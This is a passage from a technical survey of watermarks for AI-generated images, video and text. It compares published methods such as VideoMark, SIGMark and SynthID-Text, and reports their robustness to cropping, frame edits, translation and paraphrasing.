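*On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) reports less encouraging results for watermarks in the starting noise. It finds that the steps that recover the noise from a picture amplify small changes, especially spatial ones. Making these steps less sensitive would reduce the variety of pictures the model can produce.

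### Pictures generated token by token

Some image generators, like language models, generate a sequence of tokens. Each token describes a small part of the picture, and a decoder turns the sequence into pixels. A detector receives only the pixels and has to convert them back into tokens. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) tested this conversion on 1,000 sequences and found that about a third of the tokens changed even when the picture was unedited.

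Splitting a text into tokens again can change the number of tokens, for example if the detector reads the tokens A and B as a single token AB. In an image with a fixed grid of tokens, an error usually changes a token without shifting the others, so it acts as a substitution.

Two other methods reduce the damage by grouping similar tokens. In *ClusterMark*, Lukovnikov, Müller and colleagues (2025) first applied a green-list watermark to individual image tokens and found that common changes to the picture made it much harder to detect. They then put similar tokens on the same list, which greatly improved detection. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) also assigns the watermark to groups of tokens, because a token that changes during conversion usually becomes another member of its group.

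None of these watermarks uses a pseudorandom code, and nobody seems to have published a test of one on this kind of generator. The error rate alone would not rule one out. If each token carried one random bit and a third of the tokens changed at random, about 17 per cent of the bits would be wrong, which a sparse-check code can handle if the codeword is long enough. Cropping would still be a problem, because it would move the contents across the grid.

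### Dropped and inserted video frames

A video is a sequence of frames, so an editor can insert or delete whole frames. *VideoMark* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives every frame its own pseudorandom codeword. Each codeword carries a message from a long registered list, and consecutive frames carry consecutive messages. The detector decodes each frame separately and finds the closest message on the list, whose position shows where the frame belongs in the video.

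They tested this on two models that represent each frame separately, with 200 videos of 16 frames for each model. On unedited videos from ModelScope, which generates video from text, the decoder recovered every bit of a 512-bit message in each frame. With shorter messages, it also recovered every bit after they swapped neighbouring frames, duplicated one frame or removed one at random.

Ordinary editing caused much larger losses, even with only 32 bits per frame. In the table, 50 per cent is the accuracy of random guessing.

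| Change to the video | Correct message bits |
|---|---|
| Last quarter removed | 99% |
| Middle quarter removed | 75% |
| First quarter removed | 50% |
| Played at double speed | 60% |
| Frame rate raised from 10 to 24 per second | 51% |
| H.264 compression, medium setting | 63% |

The decoder seems to have lost alignment in the first three results. Each cut removes four frames and leaves twelve. If the decoder read every frame before the cut correctly and guessed the bits of every frame after it, the accuracy would be 100, 75 and 50 per cent. Removing a single frame did not cause this failure in the main test, so the matching step can handle some gaps but did not handle these.

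Compression, by contrast, leaves every frame in place. VideoShield, an older method whose detector compares the video with stored messages, still recovered 99.95 per cent of the bits at the same setting.

Alignment matters more in newer video models because they compress time as well as space. *SIGMark* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses HunyuanVideo and Wan-2.2, which turn each group of four frames into one block of noise values. If someone removes the second frame of a video, every later group contains frames from two of the original groups, and the recovered noise bears little resemblance to the original.

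Their detector restores the groups before it decodes the message:

1. It looks for sudden breaks in the motion and cuts the video there.
2. In each piece, it tries different starting points for the first group.
3. It recovers the noise of two neighbouring groups and tests them with the secret keys, since each group's position in the video has its own key.
4. If two consecutive keys fit, it accepts the starting point and divides the rest of the piece accordingly.

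The codewords thus serve as position markers that only the key holder can read. In the main robustness test, Zhu and colleagues dropped, inserted or cut out 30 frames at random in 65-frame videos.

| Method on HunyuanVideo | Unedited | Frames dropped | Frames inserted | Frames cut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMark | 71% | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| VideoShield | 99% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| SIGMark | 91% | 81% | 87% | 85% |

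The figures are again shares of correct message bits. VideoMark is intended only for models that represent frames separately, so its low scores here are expected. In a separate test with 30 inserted frames, SIGMark recovered 87 per cent of the bits with regrouping and 53 per cent without it.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that a pseudorandom code can survive insertions and deletions in a real generator. But the detector can identify each block of video noise by its key because a block holds thousands of numbers, enough for a whole codeword. A word of text has room for about one bit, so a detector can't identify individual words the same way.

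### Pseudorandom codes in language models

Text implementations are rare. Wang and colleagues included text from a DeepSeek model in their key-recovery experiments, but the purpose of those experiments was to attack the code. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) built a prototype on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They aimed to give different detectors access to different topics, so that a detector with the key for medicine would recognise only watermarked texts about medicine.

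At each step, the software divides the possible next tokens into two sets with nearly equal total probability, one for 0 and one for 1. It favors the set that matches the codeword, without changing the overall probability of any token. The detector runs the finished text through the same model to recompute the sets. The first 100 tokens carry no watermark because the detector does not have the prompt and needs some text to start from.

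For texts on five topics, the detector identified between 86 and 98 per cent with the matching key. With keys for the wrong topic, it still flagged between 14 and 33 per cent, with an average of 23. Huang, Raffel and colleagues attribute these errors to the high false alarm rate of the code they used. The average is far from the soundness expected from the theory.

Detection varied considerably between prompts, partly because the codeword has little influence on predictable text. The paper does not report the entropy of the texts or the share of wrong bits. Its timing tests used 400 and 600 tokens. Generating 400 tokens took 10.5 seconds with the watermark and 5.6 seconds without it, and detection took 4.6 seconds.

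Huang, Raffel and colleagues report no tests on edited, paraphrased or translated text. Their robustness theorem covers only substitutions, because it defines the distance between texts of different lengths as infinite. The theorem also assumes that changing a small share of the tokens corrupts at most twice that share of the recovered bits. The prototype may not meet this assumption, because its detector recalculates the model's predictions from the preceding text, so one changed word can alter how it divides the tokens at many later positions.

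Nobody appears to have built a watermark for a real language model using any of the codes proved to survive arbitrary insertions and deletions. Christ, Golowich and colleagues present theorems about their code but no experiments. Length is an obvious obstacle, since the worked example of their code used 1.36 million bits, which would require about ten novels of text at one bit per token.

### Where proofs and tests disagree

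*TANGO* (2026) describes a statistical watermark for masked diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in any order. The watermark links pairs of tokens two places apart, and its robustness theorem covers edits that leave positions aligned. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in all 100 unedited texts, but in only 34 per cent after automatic translation into Chinese and back. A green-list watermark, whose signal lies in single tokens, was still detected in 61 per cent after the same translation.

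Translation moves whole clauses, which the theorem's conditions do not cover, so the result does not contradict the theorem. Only an experiment could measure how much worse detection would become. Cropped pictures also have to be tested, because no theorem describes how a neural network will map a slightly enlarged picture back to its starting noise. Experiments can also measure performance at codeword lengths that the proofs do not cover. The image watermark works well with a codeword of 16,384 bits, which is much too short for most of the theorems.

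A test covers only the alterations that someone thought to try. The first image experiments tried ten, and none revealed that a narrow crop would remove the watermark. Repeating a test covers no new alterations, and it leaves some uncertainty even about the one tested. If a detector succeeds on all of 200 videos, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. An editor who wants to remove a watermark will look for alterations that the tests missed. A proof of robustness to every pattern of edits up to some limit includes patterns that nobody has thought of, provided that the text meets the proof's conditions on length and entropy.

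### Statistical watermarks after rewriting

The best evidence on edited text comes from statistical watermarks, which make some words slightly more likely than others. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) compared three of these watermarks on answers to 90 prompts. It tested them after random insertion, deletion or replacement of 20 per cent of the tokens, and after a 32-billion-parameter language model had paraphrased the whole answer.

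After random edits, texts carrying the paper's own watermark still scored higher than unmarked texts in more than 96 per cent of random pairs. A watermark based on the order in which the model fills in words was weakened most by edits that shift positions. After paraphrasing, none of the three watermarks was detected in more than 8.5 per cent of the texts at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. For two of them, marked texts still scored higher in 67 to 75 per cent of pairs, so some signal survived, but far too little to accuse anyone on the basis of a single text.

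The way an experiment edits text also affects what it tests. *RMCW* (2026), which describes a watermark designed to survive deletions, includes a test that replaces half of the words with entries from a dictionary of synonyms. In one example, the software replaced "at" with "atomic number 85", because At is the chemical symbol for astatine. No human editor would make this change, and it adds words, so the test of "substitutions" also included insertions.

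Google has deployed SynthID-Text, a statistical watermark that favours certain tokens according to a secret key and the preceding text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a version from MarkLLM, an open-source toolkit, rather than Google's own detector.

| Watermark, as implemented in MarkLLM | Detected before paraphrasing | Share of those still detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
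| SynthID-Text | 20% | 1.7% |
| Green list | 30% | 0% |
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 17% | 0% |

The SynthID-Text detector missed 58 of the 59 texts it had initially detected once they were paraphrased. It also flagged 5.4 per cent of unmarked texts, including a standard sentence used in typing tests.

These figures probably understate what the method can do. All three watermarks performed poorly even on unaltered text, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues had detected nearly all of their green-list texts under favourable conditions. The texts or settings may have been unsuitable. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* itself cites a 2025 evaluation in which SynthID-Text detected 49.8 per cent of texts after paraphrasing and 23.2 per cent after translation. Detection rates after these changes differ widely between the two evaluations, but in both the detector missed at least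 half of the paraphrased texts.
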